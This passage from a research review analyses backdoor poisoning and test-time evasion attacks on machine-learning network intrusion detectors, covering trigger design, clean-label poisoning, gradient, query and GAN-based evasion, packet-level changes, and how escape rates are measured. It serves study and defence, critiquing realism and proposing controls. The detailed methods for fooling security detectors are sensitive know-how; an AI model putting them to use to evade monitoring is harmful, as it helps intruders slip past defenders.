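| 5% | 40.6% | 0.011 |
| 10% | 63.4% | 0.007 |

An autoencoder trains without labels, so the features it finds may not preserve the differences that the attacker tried to create. With these features, poisoning 1% of the training data achieved very little, although the same approach had fooled gradient boosting 95% of the time. An attacker who could poison 10% would still succeed more than half the time. The success of low poisoning rates in the main experiments therefore depends heavily on how the detector represents traffic.

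### How visible the poisoned traffic is

Severi and colleagues tested whether an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, could find the poisoned windows. An isolation forest splits data at random and treats points that end up alone after few splits as anomalies. They trained it on clean data and tested it at a poisoning rate of 1%. Its F1 scores were between 0.012 and 0.019.

These scores are very poor. If 1% of the test points were poisoned, flagging every point would give an F1 score of about 0.02. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector ranks poisoned points above clean ones across all thresholds, was between 0.045 and 0.099. Random ranking would give about 0.01 under the same assumption. The isolation forest therefore picked up some signal, but far too little for an analyst to act on.

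With entropy ranking, the generated triggers were easier to find by this measure than the other two, scoring 0.078 compared with 0.056 for the full trigger and 0.045 for the reduced one. They did best in another test, which used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare how the values of each log field were distributed in the clean and poisoned training sets. The distance is zero for identical distributions. All three triggers stayed well below 0.24, the distance between benign traffic in the ordinary training and test sets. At a poisoning rate of 1%, though, most of the traffic in the clean and poisoned sets is the same, so the distance would probably have been small for almost any trigger.

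The generated trigger has a more basic problem, which is that the Bayesian network could produce records no real TCP connection would leave behind. Severi and colleagues acknowledge this. TCP connections go through a fixed sequence of states, so they suggest checking each record against a formal model of the protocol and discarding those that fail. Without that check, the generated trigger, which worked best against the neural network, has the weakest guarantee that an attacker can send it.

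They mention a second difficulty with Zeek, which tracks related connections, such as those in the file transfer protocol FTP. If one of two related connections falls into the next time window, the trigger may contain only the other, and the log may not match what the attacker planned. An attacker would have to find such cases in advance and avoid them.

### Triggers made of extra packets

An attacker can also place a trigger at a lower level, in the packets themselves. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Ajesh Koyatan Chathoth and Stephen Lee insert short bursts of extra packets into recordings of benign traffic. Their attacker knows which features the victim uses but not the model's design, and supplies only benign traffic, usually from a single device. The victim gets the attack traffic for training from trusted sources. The attack is therefore clean-label, like that of Severi and colleagues.

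The detectors in this study use up to 115 running statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of packet sizes and the irregularity of packet timing. If a device has sent four packets of 60 bytes each, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 0. An attacker who adds three packets of 150 bytes raises the mean to about 99 and the standard deviation to about 45 without altering the software that computes them.

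A carelessly inserted burst would be easy to notice. When Chathoth and Lee copied existing packets into a recording without adjusting them, Wireshark, a common program for inspecting traffic, displayed warnings about reused ports and acknowledgements of data that wasn't in the recording. They therefore gave the new packets consistent sequence numbers, fitted them into the gaps between existing packets, and added replies to them where the original packets had replies. Wireshark then showed no warnings in their example.

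Chathoth and Lee tested the attack on an industrial control system with an electric pump and on a network of nine household and similar devices. The table shows results for detectors whose training data was 2% poisoned. For comparison, they also flipped labels from malicious to benign, without any trigger, until every attack got past the detector.

| Attack | Success with trigger, 2% of data poisoned | Labels flipped for 100% success |
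|---|---|---|
| Flooding with Modbus (industrial control) messages | 98% | 60% |
| Flooding with ICMP (network status) messages | 97% | 35% |
| Flooding with TCP connection requests | 82% | 45% |
| Interception between two devices | 78% | 40% |
| Wiretapping | 95% | 35% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 92% | 15% |
| Mirai botnet | 39% | 80% |

The backdoor has an easier task than the label-flipping baseline, which helps make the trigger look very efficient. Label flipping has to make the detector misclassify an entire kind of attack, while the backdoor only has to make it misclassify traffic with the trigger. The comparison is also between complete success with flipped labels and partial success with the trigger. A dirty-label backdoor with the same trigger would have been a better baseline because it would have shown what the attacker loses by leaving the labels correct.

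Chathoth and Lee count all triggered samples that the poisoned model misclassified, but they do not report the same test on a clean model, so some of the measured success may be ordinary evasion. This omission matters more than in Severi and colleagues' study because the added packets are not copied from malicious traffic, and they might make a flood harder to detect even for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned models still recognised attacks without the trigger, so the poisoning had not broken them.

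Chathoth and Lee suggest that the Mirai result may have been weak because the dataset was small and each device contributed few packets, which gave the attacker little to poison. Shortening the delay between the trigger packets improved the result. Longer bursts also worked better across the datasets, presumably because they shift the running statistics further. Raising the poisoning rate made little difference until the rate passed a threshold, which was much lower with a trigger than with label flipping alone.

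Attack traffic carrying the trigger could also evade detection when it came from a different device than the poisoned training traffic. In a separate test on fuzzing attacks, Chathoth and Lee trained detectors on different groups of features and found that the detectors using packet-size features were the easiest to fool. This makes sense because the trigger's packets all have the same length.

Chathoth and Lee then tried to find the backdoor with activation clustering. Activations are the numbers that a neural network's last hidden layer produces for each input, and the network computes its output from them. If the network labels triggered attacks "benign" for a different reason than ordinary benign traffic, the two groups' activations should form separate clusters. Chathoth and Lee divided the samples that a poisoned model had labelled benign into two clusters, but both contained triggered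 attacks.

Chathoth and Lee also calculated silhouette scores, which measure how well separated clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.62 for two clusters, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four. They take the lower score for two clusters as a sign that the backdoor is hard to detect. The scores alone don't establish this, because benign traffic from different devices could form several clusters while the triggered attacks form a separate one. The mixing of triggered and benign samples is stronger evidence, though it concerns only one detection method.

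### Edited recordings and live networks

Both studies inserted their triggers into recorded traffic. In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues (2026) argue that this still differs from what an attacker does. An attacker can run commands on machines they control, but can't edit packets after a router has captured them. The captured packets may also differ from those the machine sent, because networks lose and retransmit some. Adding bytes to a recording leaves the rest of the traffic unchanged, but on a live network the extra load may affect when other packets arrive.

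Severi and colleagues' full and reduced triggers come fairly close to meeting this objection, since they consist of whole connections that a machine once made. But repeating those connections may not produce the same log entries, because these also depend on whether the machine at the other end rejects the connection and how much data it returns. In the worked example, the attacker needs eleven rejections, and would have to find machines that still reject the connection or set some up. The trigger might also be split across two time windows, with six rejections in one row and five in the next, so neither row would contain the pattern the model learned.

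For *PCAP-Backdoor*, the objection matters less in training than in the later attack. Chathoth and Lee assume that the victim trains on data from outside sources, so an attacker could supply an edited recording. But the attack traffic has to cross the victim's live network, where the attacker can't edit in replies to the trigger packets and needs another machine to send them.

Verkerken and colleagues reviewed 316 papers and examined the 201 that appeared to test attacks on learning intrusion detectors. They found none in which researchers tried to evade a detector by running different commands on the attacker's machine, and only 12 in which researchers collected their own traffic from a real network. They suspect the reasons are practical, since such an experiment requires a working network on which to run the attack, capture the traffic and recompute the features, while most researchers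 rely on public recordings from networks they can't access.

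## How does test-time evasion work, and how often does it succeed?

In test-time evasion, the attacker changes attack traffic so that a trained detector fails to flag it, without tampering with the training data. Published success rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, largely because researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can change and find out.

### The smallest change that works

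Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026), in *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, state the attacker's problem as an optimisation. Let x be the row of features for an attack flow, f the detector and δ the change to the row. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = 0 and δ ≥ 0.

The bars stand for the size of the change. Some researchers measure it by the largest change to any one feature, others by the distance between the old and new rows or by the number of features changed. Domico and colleagues allow changes to only three features, which are bytes, packets and duration. The condition δ ≥ 0 means that these can only increase, because malware can pad its packets, send extra ones or wait, but it can't leave out packets that the attack needs. Many studies instead set a limit ε on the size of the change and look for the most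 effective change within it.

Suppose a detector uses two features, packet rate r and average packet size m, both scaled from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented.) Its score is z = 6r − 4m − 1, and it labels a flow as an attack if z is above 0. A flood with r = 0.8 and m = 0.2 scores 3. If the attacker lowers r and raises m by 0.31 each, the score drops by 3.1 to −0.1 and the detector misses the flood. But if slowing the flood would ruin it, the attacker can only pad the packets, and has to raise m by more than 0.75, to above 0.95. The detector would therefore look much weaker in a study that allows both changes than in one that allows only padding.

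### Using the model's gradient

In this example the attacker can read the best direction from the coefficients 6 and −4. In a neural network the gradient has the same role, since it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature rises. The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, write as

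x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. Each feature moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

Both methods require access to the model itself. They also don't work directly on decision trees, because a tiny change in a feature usually doesn't change the outcome of any split. Attacking a tree model with PGD therefore requires a neural network or another smooth model as a surrogate.

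Domico and colleagues compared the resources needed by several evasion methods on four kinds of model and four datasets. Each method could add at most 100 kilobytes, 100 packets and 100 seconds to a flow. One method was an agent, a small neural network trained by trial and error to evade a surrogate model with small changes. The others could make at most 1,000 queries per flow.

| Method | Computing time per flow | Average packets added | Average delay added | Success |
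|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (gradients) | 82.9 ms | 46 | 33.6 s | 58.9% |
| HopSkipJump (queries) | 368 ms | 8 | 3.3 s | 54.6% |
| Fuzzing (brute-force search) | 709 ms | 50 | 33.5 s | 58.7% |
| Pre-trained agent | 5.7 ms | 39 | 27.9 s | 47.9% |

Brute force did as well as gradients, so under such generous limits, using gradients mainly saved computing time. HopSkipJump succeeded almost as often with far smaller changes. The agent took about 36 minutes to train, but after that it needed only half a megabyte of memory and no surrogate, so it could run on a hijacked router or camera. The computing times exclude any wait for a real detector to respond.

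Success also depends on the kind of attack. When Domico and colleagues raised the agent's limits from zero to the maximum, the success rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points for categories such as floods and password guessing, which a detector recognises largely by volume. It rose much less for malware, and they attribute this to signs, such as ports and connection flags, that padding and delay don't alter.

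### Attacking through a surrogate

An attacker who can't get the model can develop the attack on a surrogate. Domico and colleagues tested how much success depends on what the attacker knows. The success rates they report for the 16 combinations of model and dataset average about 53% when the attacker knows the model type and has traffic from the target network. The average is 30% with that traffic but not the model type, and 21% with only traffic from other networks, whether or not the attacker knows the model type. Traffic from the target network therefore helped the attacker more than knowing the model type.

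Success rates varied widely around these averages. With neither kind of knowledge, the agent got 64% of attacks past a random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but no more than 1% past boosted trees on two datasets of traffic from connected devices. Even with full knowledge, it got only 3% and 6% past boosted trees on those two datasets.

### Repeated queries

An attacker can also query the detector by sending an altered flow and watching whether the target responds. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, tested five methods that need only the detector's label, "benign" or "malicious". The simplest, Pointwise, adds random noise to the features until the detector labels the flow benign. It then restores the features to their original values one at a time, keeping each restored value if the label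 is still benign. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the gradient from the labels of many slightly different flows.

Zhang and colleagues attacked three neural networks trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They allowed changes of up to 20% to each of 22 features, most of them related to timing, and rejected rows with contradictory values, such as an average above the maximum. Under these rules, no method succeeded more than 35.7% of the time against any network. On average, Pointwise succeeded 31% of the time and needed 357 queries per success. HopSkipJump succeeded about as often but needed 54,000 queries per success. The least effective method succeeded 17% of the time and needed 95,000.

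The evasion success rate was close to zero for two kinds of flood attack and around 56% for infiltration. But when the same types of neural network had to identify the type of attack, they mistook 91% to 97% of unaltered infiltration flows for benign traffic. Some of the success on infiltration therefore probably had little to do with the evasion method.

The number of queries needed is a serious obstacle on a real network. A detector that only alerts an analyst gives the attacker no feedback, and one that blocks traffic will have blocked hundreds of attempts before the first success. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that looks for such runs of similar queries.

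Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tried to avoid explicit queries by sending slightly altered traffic and monitoring the detector's response time, processor and memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. Statistical tests linked changes in these measurements to four features: duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second. After they altered the sensitive features, a random forest caught 44% of attacks, down from 97%.

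Ennaji and colleagues describe the attack as fully black-box, but an outsider can't normally read the processor and memory use of someone else's detector. The attack also caused false alarms, since missed attacks alone can't explain the fall in precision from 97% to 48%. If half the test flows were attacks, the figures imply that the detector flagged nearly half of the benign flows. The researchers must then have altered benign traffic too, which an attacker usually doesn't control.

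### Networks that generate altered records

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. To evade a detector, the generator alters attack records, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the altered records from benign ones. Once trained, the generator can alter new records without a separate search for each.

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) is the best-known example. Its generator took an attack record from NSL-KDD and random noise as input, and produced an altered record. The discriminator learned to imitate the detector from the labels the detector gave to normal and altered records, and its output was used to train the generator. Lin and colleagues left unchanged the features they considered essential to each attack. For denial-of-service attacks, these were the basic properties of the connection and the statistics on connections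 in the previous two seconds.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, seven detectors caught between 73% and 85% of the original denial-of-service records but less than 2% of the altered ones. The result depended heavily on how many features the generator could change. When 12 more features were held fixed, detection of altered records ranged from 0.6% for one detector to 71% for another, which had caught 77% of the originals. Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that gain unauthorised access, but the detectors caught at most 13% of the original records, so altering them could not lower detection much.

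*DEMGAN* (Xu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used several generators so that each could specialise in a different pattern of traffic. To discourage large changes, the generators' loss included a term based on the average squared difference between the original and altered features. The average evasion rate against five detectors was 97.42% on CIC-IDS2017 and 87.51% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In a separate timing test, 100,000 altered records took about 5,125 seconds, or 51 milliseconds each.

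Xu and colleagues then retrained the detectors with altered records, which raised recognition of such records by an average of 86.78 percentage points. This shows that a detector can learn to recognise a particular generator's output. An attacker could then train a new generator against the retrained detector, but Xu and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Why the highest rates don't carry over to a network

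Both GAN studies altered feature records, which may then describe traffic that can't exist. IDSGAN's generator could freely change statistics on the last 100 connections but not those on the previous two seconds. A flood that opens hundreds of connections to one machine in two seconds also fills most of the last 100, so the two groups of features can't vary independently. The generator could also change whether a login had succeeded, although a flood of half-open connections never reaches a login. Xu and colleagues kept addresses, the protocol and the count of acknowledgement flags unchanged, but this doesn't ensure that the remaining features are consistent with one another.

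Researchers still use this kind of test in 2026, though several now state its limits. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each attack flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. Moving the flows the whole way would give every attack the same values on the alterable features, whatever its purpose. The paper acknowledges that an attacker may be unable to produce such flows. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) limits changes to a tenth of the normalised scale and argues that an attacker could plausibly make them, but does not guarantee it. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their evasion results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that the traffic is possible.

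Bunzel and Siwakoti show that evasion can fail when the altered data is converted back to packets. They used PANDA, a method by Swain and colleagues that turns a sequence of 235 packets into a greyscale image so that image attacks can be applied to it. PANDA changes only the bits that encode the time between packets. The altered images evaded an autoencoder in memory, but when they were saved as packet recordings and read back, the scores returned almost to those of the unaltered attack. Times in a recording must be whole microseconds, and a packet can't arrive before the one ahead of it. The attack also shifted bits by a half, although a real bit can only be 0 or 1.

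Even valid traffic may no longer work as an attack. A password-guessing program that waits a minute between attempts may look harmless, but it will also guess far fewer passwords. A study that edits records can't show this loss, because it never runs the attack.

An evasion rate can also be unrealistic if the attack depends on many queries to the detector. IDSGAN needs the detector's labels throughout training, which lasted 100 passes through the data. Lin and colleagues could get those labels easily because they had built the detectors themselves.

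### Changing real packets

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, searched for changes to the packets instead. Their main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of small autoencoders that uses running statistics of packet sizes, counts and timing. Their attacker doesn't know the model and never queries it, but collects some benign traffic and may know which features the detector uses.

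The attack has two steps. A GAN first finds a row f* that a surrogate labels benign and that is as close as possible to the original attack's row. The attacker then looks for real traffic that comes close to this target. If t is the original traffic, t′ an altered version, and E the program that computes features from packets, the second step is to

minimise the distance between E(t′) and f* over all permitted versions t′ of t.

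Packet features can't be differentiated with respect to the packets themselves, so Han and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidate versions of the attack traffic and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. The search could change the timing of the original packets and add packets that the victim would ignore, but it couldn't delete or reorder packets. In the main tests, it could add up to one packet for every two originals and make the attack take up to five times as long.

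The table gives the share of originally detected attack traffic that passed Kitsune after the changes.

| Attack | Attacker knows the features | Attacker doesn't know the features |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

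The evasion rate was above 97% in half of the cases, but only for an attacker who could compute the same features as Kitsune. For the distributed flood, the attack lowered Kitsune's anomaly scores by more than 99.9%, but many stayed above the threshold because they had started so high. With tighter limits on added packets and time, the evasion rate was 20 to 30 percentage points lower in most cases.

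Some of this success didn't require machine learning. Randomly spreading out the packets got 63% of the Mirai botnet traffic past Kitsune, but only 14% of the distributed flood. When Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's model flow features instead of packet statistics, the full attack's evasion rate on the botnet traffic fell from 99% to 39%. However, flow features made a support vector machine easier to evade.

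Han and colleagues built test networks and replayed the altered traffic on them to check that the attacks still worked. Each attack kept its main effect. The Mirai scan, for example, still found the same eight vulnerable devices. The floods used less bandwidth, however, because their packets were further apart. Replaying recorded traffic is weaker evidence than running the attack program live, as Verkerken and colleagues' distinction between the two implies, but it is far stronger evidence than most evasion studies provide.

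The paper also proposes a defence in which the defender runs the attack against their own detector, measures how far it pushes each feature towards its target, and removes the 20% of features that are easiest to manipulate. This cut evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1 score by no more than about 5%. Retraining on altered feature rows helped little and inconsistently, whereas *DEMGAN* reported a large gain from retraining. Han and colleagues argue that retraining makes it harder to find a target row but leaves the vulnerable features in place, so altered traffic can still exploit them. Xu and colleagues tested their retrained detectors on generated rows, where this problem doesn't arise.

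Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *DeepRed*, presented at the WOOT security workshop in 2025. They built a working system for controlling a hijacked machine, running commands on it and stealing files. They used queries to train a surrogate, used a GAN to find promising changes to the features, and then made those changes in live control traffic by padding or adding packets. Some attacks changed only one feature, or one feature of a single packet. They say the attacker didn't know the target detectors' features, training data or design.

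Under these conditions, detection rates fell by up to 20%, and the control system continued to work. That drop is far below the 97% in *DEMGAN*, but the studies also differ in their detectors, attacks and measures of success, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much harder evasion is with real traffic. Still, it suggests that a high success rate on feature records is a poor guide to how often a working attack will evade detection.

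### One change for many flows

Most of these methods compute a new change for each flow. An attacker can instead compute one universal perturbation v and add it to every attack flow. The attacker looks for a v no larger than ε that gives f(x + v) = 0 for as many attack flows x as possible. This search may be slow, but altering each flow afterwards takes almost no computation.

One change can work on many attacks against the detector with the score z = 6r − 4m − 1, because lowering r and raising m by 0.31 each reduces the score by 3.1 for any flow. Four attacks with scores of 1.5, 2.4, 3 and 4.5 end up at −1.6, −0.7, −0.1 and 1.4, so three of the four pass. In a neural network, the same change affects different flows differently, but it can still work on many of them if the network uses similar features to recognise them.

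Ennaji and colleagues review a method of this kind by Sheatsley and colleagues, which finds the feature changes that are most frequent and effective across many samples and combines them into one perturbation. They write that the method takes network rules into account, but that it is unclear how it enforces them. In real traffic, adding the same packets to different flows also doesn't produce the same v. As with a trigger made of extra connections, the packets shift an average a lot in a short flow and hardly at all in a long one.

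This form of evasion is the closest to a backdoor trigger, but the attacker has to find an existing weakness and can't control how strong it is. A poisoner can choose a pattern that has no effect on a clean model's output and give it one, such as subtracting 8 from the raw score in the earlier example. An experimenter can also use the same pattern both ways, adding it to attack traffic against a clean model and planting it as a trigger in a poisoned one.

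## What does an escape rate measure, and when are two of them comparable?

An escape rate is the share of attack samples that a detector labels benign, but studies differ in which samples they count. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that studies also differ in datasets and settings, which makes their findings hard to compare.

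### Three ways to count escapes

Let A be the set of attack flows in a test, T the alteration (a perturbation or a trigger) and f the detector under attack. As before, f(x) = 0 means that the detector labels flow x benign. C is the set of flows in A that the clean model catches in their original form. The three common measures are:

- Raw escape rate = |{x in A : f(T(x)) = 0}| / |A|
- Escape rate among caught flows = |{x in C : f(T(x)) = 0}| / |C|
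- Drop in detection rate = share of A caught without the alteration − share of A caught with it

The raw rate includes attacks that would have escaped anyway. The other two measures exclude or subtract them.

In an invented example, a clean model catches 950 of the 1,000 attack flows in a test. One attacker perturbs the flows and gets 700 of the 950 past the clean model. Another poisons the training data and uses a trigger to get 900 of the 950 past the poisoned model. We assume that the 50 flows the clean model missed also escape after either alteration, and we measure both drops in detection from the clean model's rate of 95%.

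| Measure | Perturbation, clean model | Trigger, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw escape rate | 750 of 1,000, or 75% | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
| Escape rate among caught flows | 700 of 950, or 73.7% | 900 of 950, or 94.7% |
| Drop in detection rate | From 95% to 25%, or 70 points | From 95% to 5%, or 90 points |

The choice of measure makes little difference here because the clean model caught nearly everything. It matters a great deal when a detector already misses most unaltered attacks, as some did in the IDSGAN experiments. Lin and colleagues report detection rates before and after the attack, and an "evasion increase rate", which is 1 minus the ratio of the second rate to the first. For the perturbation above, this is 1 − 25/95, or 73.7%, the same as the escape rate among caught flows. The two measures agree only if every flow that escaped before the alteration still escapes after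 it.

| IDSGAN test | Caught before | Caught after | Raw escape rate | Drop in detection | Evasion increase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, SVM | 82.37% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 82.33 points | 99.95% |
| Unauthorised access, SVM | 0.68% | 0% | 100% | 0.68 points | 100% |
| Denial of service, nearest-neighbour classifier, more features held fixed | 77.22% | 70.97% | 29.03% | 6.25 points | 8.09% |

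In the second row, the alteration helped fewer than one record in a hundred, although two of the measures make the attack look perfect. In the third row, most of the records that escaped would have done so unaltered, so the raw rate of 29% overstates the alteration's effect.

Most backdoor papers use the term "attack success rate", but *VulnerGAN* uses "escape rate". *PCAP-Backdoor* and Jang and colleagues report raw rates. Severi and colleagues report the rate among flows caught by a clean model, which is trained on the same original data and with the same random seed as the backdoored model. Among the evasion studies, Han and colleagues also count only traffic the detector originally caught, while Hajizadeh and colleagues report the drop in detection.

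Spelter and colleagues use two definitions of escape rate in one paper. Their formula covers only samples that the model under test doesn't already label benign, but their algorithm covers every attack sample, including those the model already misses.

Ariffin and colleagues indirectly estimate the share of triggered flows that pass as benign. They subtract the clean model's errors on an attack class from the poisoned model's errors on that class, then divide by the number of triggered flows added in that round. Six of their nine estimates lie between 95% and 100%, but the other three are impossible, at 150%, 199% and 220%. The 150% estimate comes from a round that added only 20 triggered flows, in which the poisoned model made 30 more errors than the clean one. Ariffin and colleagues attribute the excess to ordinary variation between two separately trained models. In the other two cases,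 the test set still contained triggered flows from an earlier round, but the denominator counted only the new ones. Directly counting the triggered flows that the poisoned model labelled benign would have avoided the problem.

*Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) evaluates backdoors by F1 score, which can't be converted into an escape rate because it also depends on false alarms. The lowest F1 score it reports for a backdoored model is 0.87. If attacks are the positive class, a detector with that score could miss between 0% and 23% of them.

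### Testing both models with and without the alteration

The trigger in the example got 94.7% of the caught flows past the poisoned model. Suppose that in the control, 600 of the 950 flows escape the clean model with the same trigger. The experimenter should also run the unaltered flows through the poisoned model, which brings the full test to four parts.

| Model | Escapes without the trigger | Escapes with the trigger |
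|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 950 | 600 of 950, or 63.2% |
| Poisoned | 10 of 950, or 1.1% | 900 of 950, or 94.7% |

Poisoning adds 31.6 percentage points to the trigger's success rate, and the other 63.2 points are ordinary evasion. The clean model misses none of the unaltered flows because the experimenter selected flows it had caught. The poisoned model misses ten, which could be due to damage from the poisoning or to chance. A second clean model trained with a different random seed would probably miss a few too. If poisoning caused all ten misses, about 30.5 points of its effect depend on the trigger.

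The perturbation's 73.7% escape rate can be compared with the trigger's 63.2% because both come from the clean model. The perturbation is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can't alter the training data. After poisoning, the trigger's rate is 21 points higher than the perturbation's, but this difference understates the effect of poisoning because the trigger started 10.5 points lower.

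Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on image classifiers in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*. They call a trigger positive if it already pushes a clean model towards the attacker's label, neutral if it has no effect and negative if it pushes the model away. They poisoned 1% of a standard image dataset with false labels and tested each trigger on both a clean model and a poisoned one.

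| Trigger | Success on clean model | Success on poisoned model | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, optimised for the target label | 74.82% | 99.91% | 25.09 points |
| Neutral, a fixed patch as in BadNets | 0.52% | 99.87% | 99.35 points |
| Negative, optimised against the target label | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The first two triggers were almost equally successful in the end, but poisoning accounted for nearly all of the patch's success and only a quarter of the optimised trigger's. A study that reported only the third column would not show this difference.

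Huang and colleagues also varied the surrogate model on which they computed the optimised pattern. The pattern's success rate on the clean model ranged from 41% to 76%, and poisoning added between 21 and 41 percentage points. Poisoning added least when the surrogate had the same design as the victim's model, because the pattern already evaded detection well without it.

### When the control matters most

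The control on the clean model matters most when the trigger looks benign, like the connection flag that Jang and colleagues set to values typical of normal traffic. Triggers taken from malicious traffic, such as those of Severi and colleagues, are less likely to get an attack past a clean model and may even make it easier to catch. The control is still worth running for these triggers, because a model's response to a combination of values can't always be predicted from the individual features.

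A trigger with no obvious meaning, such as a slightly unusual time-to-live, falls in between. The clean model has seen few examples with that value, so its response is hard to predict. Spelter and colleagues found that clean models are often highly sensitive to changes in a single feature, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that anyone has poisoned the model.

Clean-label attacks need particular care because optimised triggers help them so much. In Huang and colleagues' clean-label test with half the training images poisoned, the optimised trigger succeeded 97% of the time on one dataset, while a patch succeeded only 24% of the time. Part of this gap is probably due to evasion, given how well similar patterns worked on clean models.

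### What a fair comparison holds equal

Even with the control, a comparison between evasion and a backdoor is fair only if both use the same dataset, the same kind of detector and the same false-alarm rate. The alterations should be similar in size and leave the intrusion working. Both attackers should have the same knowledge of the detector, apart from the poisoner's access to the training data, and the experimenter should repeat both attacks over the same number of training runs.

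*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) provides evidence on how much these conditions affect evasion. Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017: a random forest, boosted trees, a convolutional neural network and a transformer. The attacker could change 42 features, such as outgoing packet sizes and timing, by at most ε on a standardised logarithmic scale. An ε of 0.2 allows a typical feature to roughly double, and 0.5 allows it to grow fivefold. The table gives raw escape rates, averaged over five training runs. Counting only the attack flows that were caught before alteration would give almost identical rates, because the detectors caught at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks.

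| Method | ε | Random forest | Boosted trees | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| PGD on a surrogate | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 24.2% | 2.6% |
| PGD on the detector itself | 0.2 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| PGD on the detector itself | 0.5 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 78.0% | 17.6% |
| Search using the detector's score | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
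| Search using the detector's score | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 81.3% | 33.3% |

Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the success of the score-based search against the convolutional network from 9% to 81%, but the search hardly affected the random forest at either size. PGD's success against the convolutional network rose from 24% to 78% when it had access to the network instead of a surrogate. A backdoor with a 70% success rate would therefore look worse than evasion or far better, depending on which of these results it was compared with. The random changes are also a useful control, because they show that the neural networks failed because of the direction of the change and not just its size.

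The size of the change also matters for a backdoor. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) identifies three factors that determine a backdoor's effect: the share of poisoned data, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. If a trigger consists of extra connections and a perturbation consists of padding, the experimenter can compare their sizes by the packets, bytes and seconds each adds.

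How much the attacker knows can affect one measure of success far more than another. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker wanted to hide one request for a patient's record and the other requests made as cover. With complete knowledge of the access logs, the success rates were 77% for the target request and 100% for the cover requests. With partial knowledge, they were 70% and 25%.

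The false-alarm rate matters because an operator can catch more altered attacks by lowering the alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms. Zaro set every threshold so that the detector would flag about 1% of benign flows. In a backdoor study, the experimenter should set the threshold separately for the clean and poisoned models, because poisoning may shift the scores of benign traffic.

It is harder to check whether the attack still works. Zaro tested eight relationships between features, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows violated these relationships, depending on the method and the size of the change. These violations did little to inflate the escape rates, however. With the relationships enforced, the score-based search at ε = 0.5 still got 79% of flows past the convolutional network, compared with 81% without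 them. Zaro notes that even when a flow's features are consistent, real packets may not be able to produce it. As in other studies that edit records, nobody ran the altered attacks.

### What an average can hide

Training involves chance, for example in a network's starting values and in which flows the attacker poisons, so the same attack may produce a strong backdoor in one run and none in another. Suppose a trigger succeeds 98% of the time in four runs and 2% of the time in the fifth. Its average is 78.8%, which is far from the result of any single run. A second trigger that succeeds 79% of the time in every run has nearly the same average, but an attacker using the first trigger has a one-in-five chance of ending up without a working backdoor.

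Severi and colleagues observed something similar, with success rates that tended to cluster at two levels. In their test with learned features, the success rate at 2% poisoning averaged 16.6% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points.

An experimenter who trains one poisoned model and tests it on 10,000 triggered flows gets a precise estimate of that model's escape rate, but has tried to plant the backdoor only once. Testing more flows wouldn't show how often such attempts fail. Ariffin and colleagues used a single random seed for all their runs, so their results can't show this either.

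Evasion results also vary between runs. In Zaro's study, the score-based search at ε = 0.5 got between 68.5% and 92.9% of flows past the convolutional network, depending on the run. The variation was even larger in a separate test, in which Zaro trained detectors without any botnet traffic and then checked whether they caught it. The transformer caught 88.2% of the botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, for an average of about 18%.

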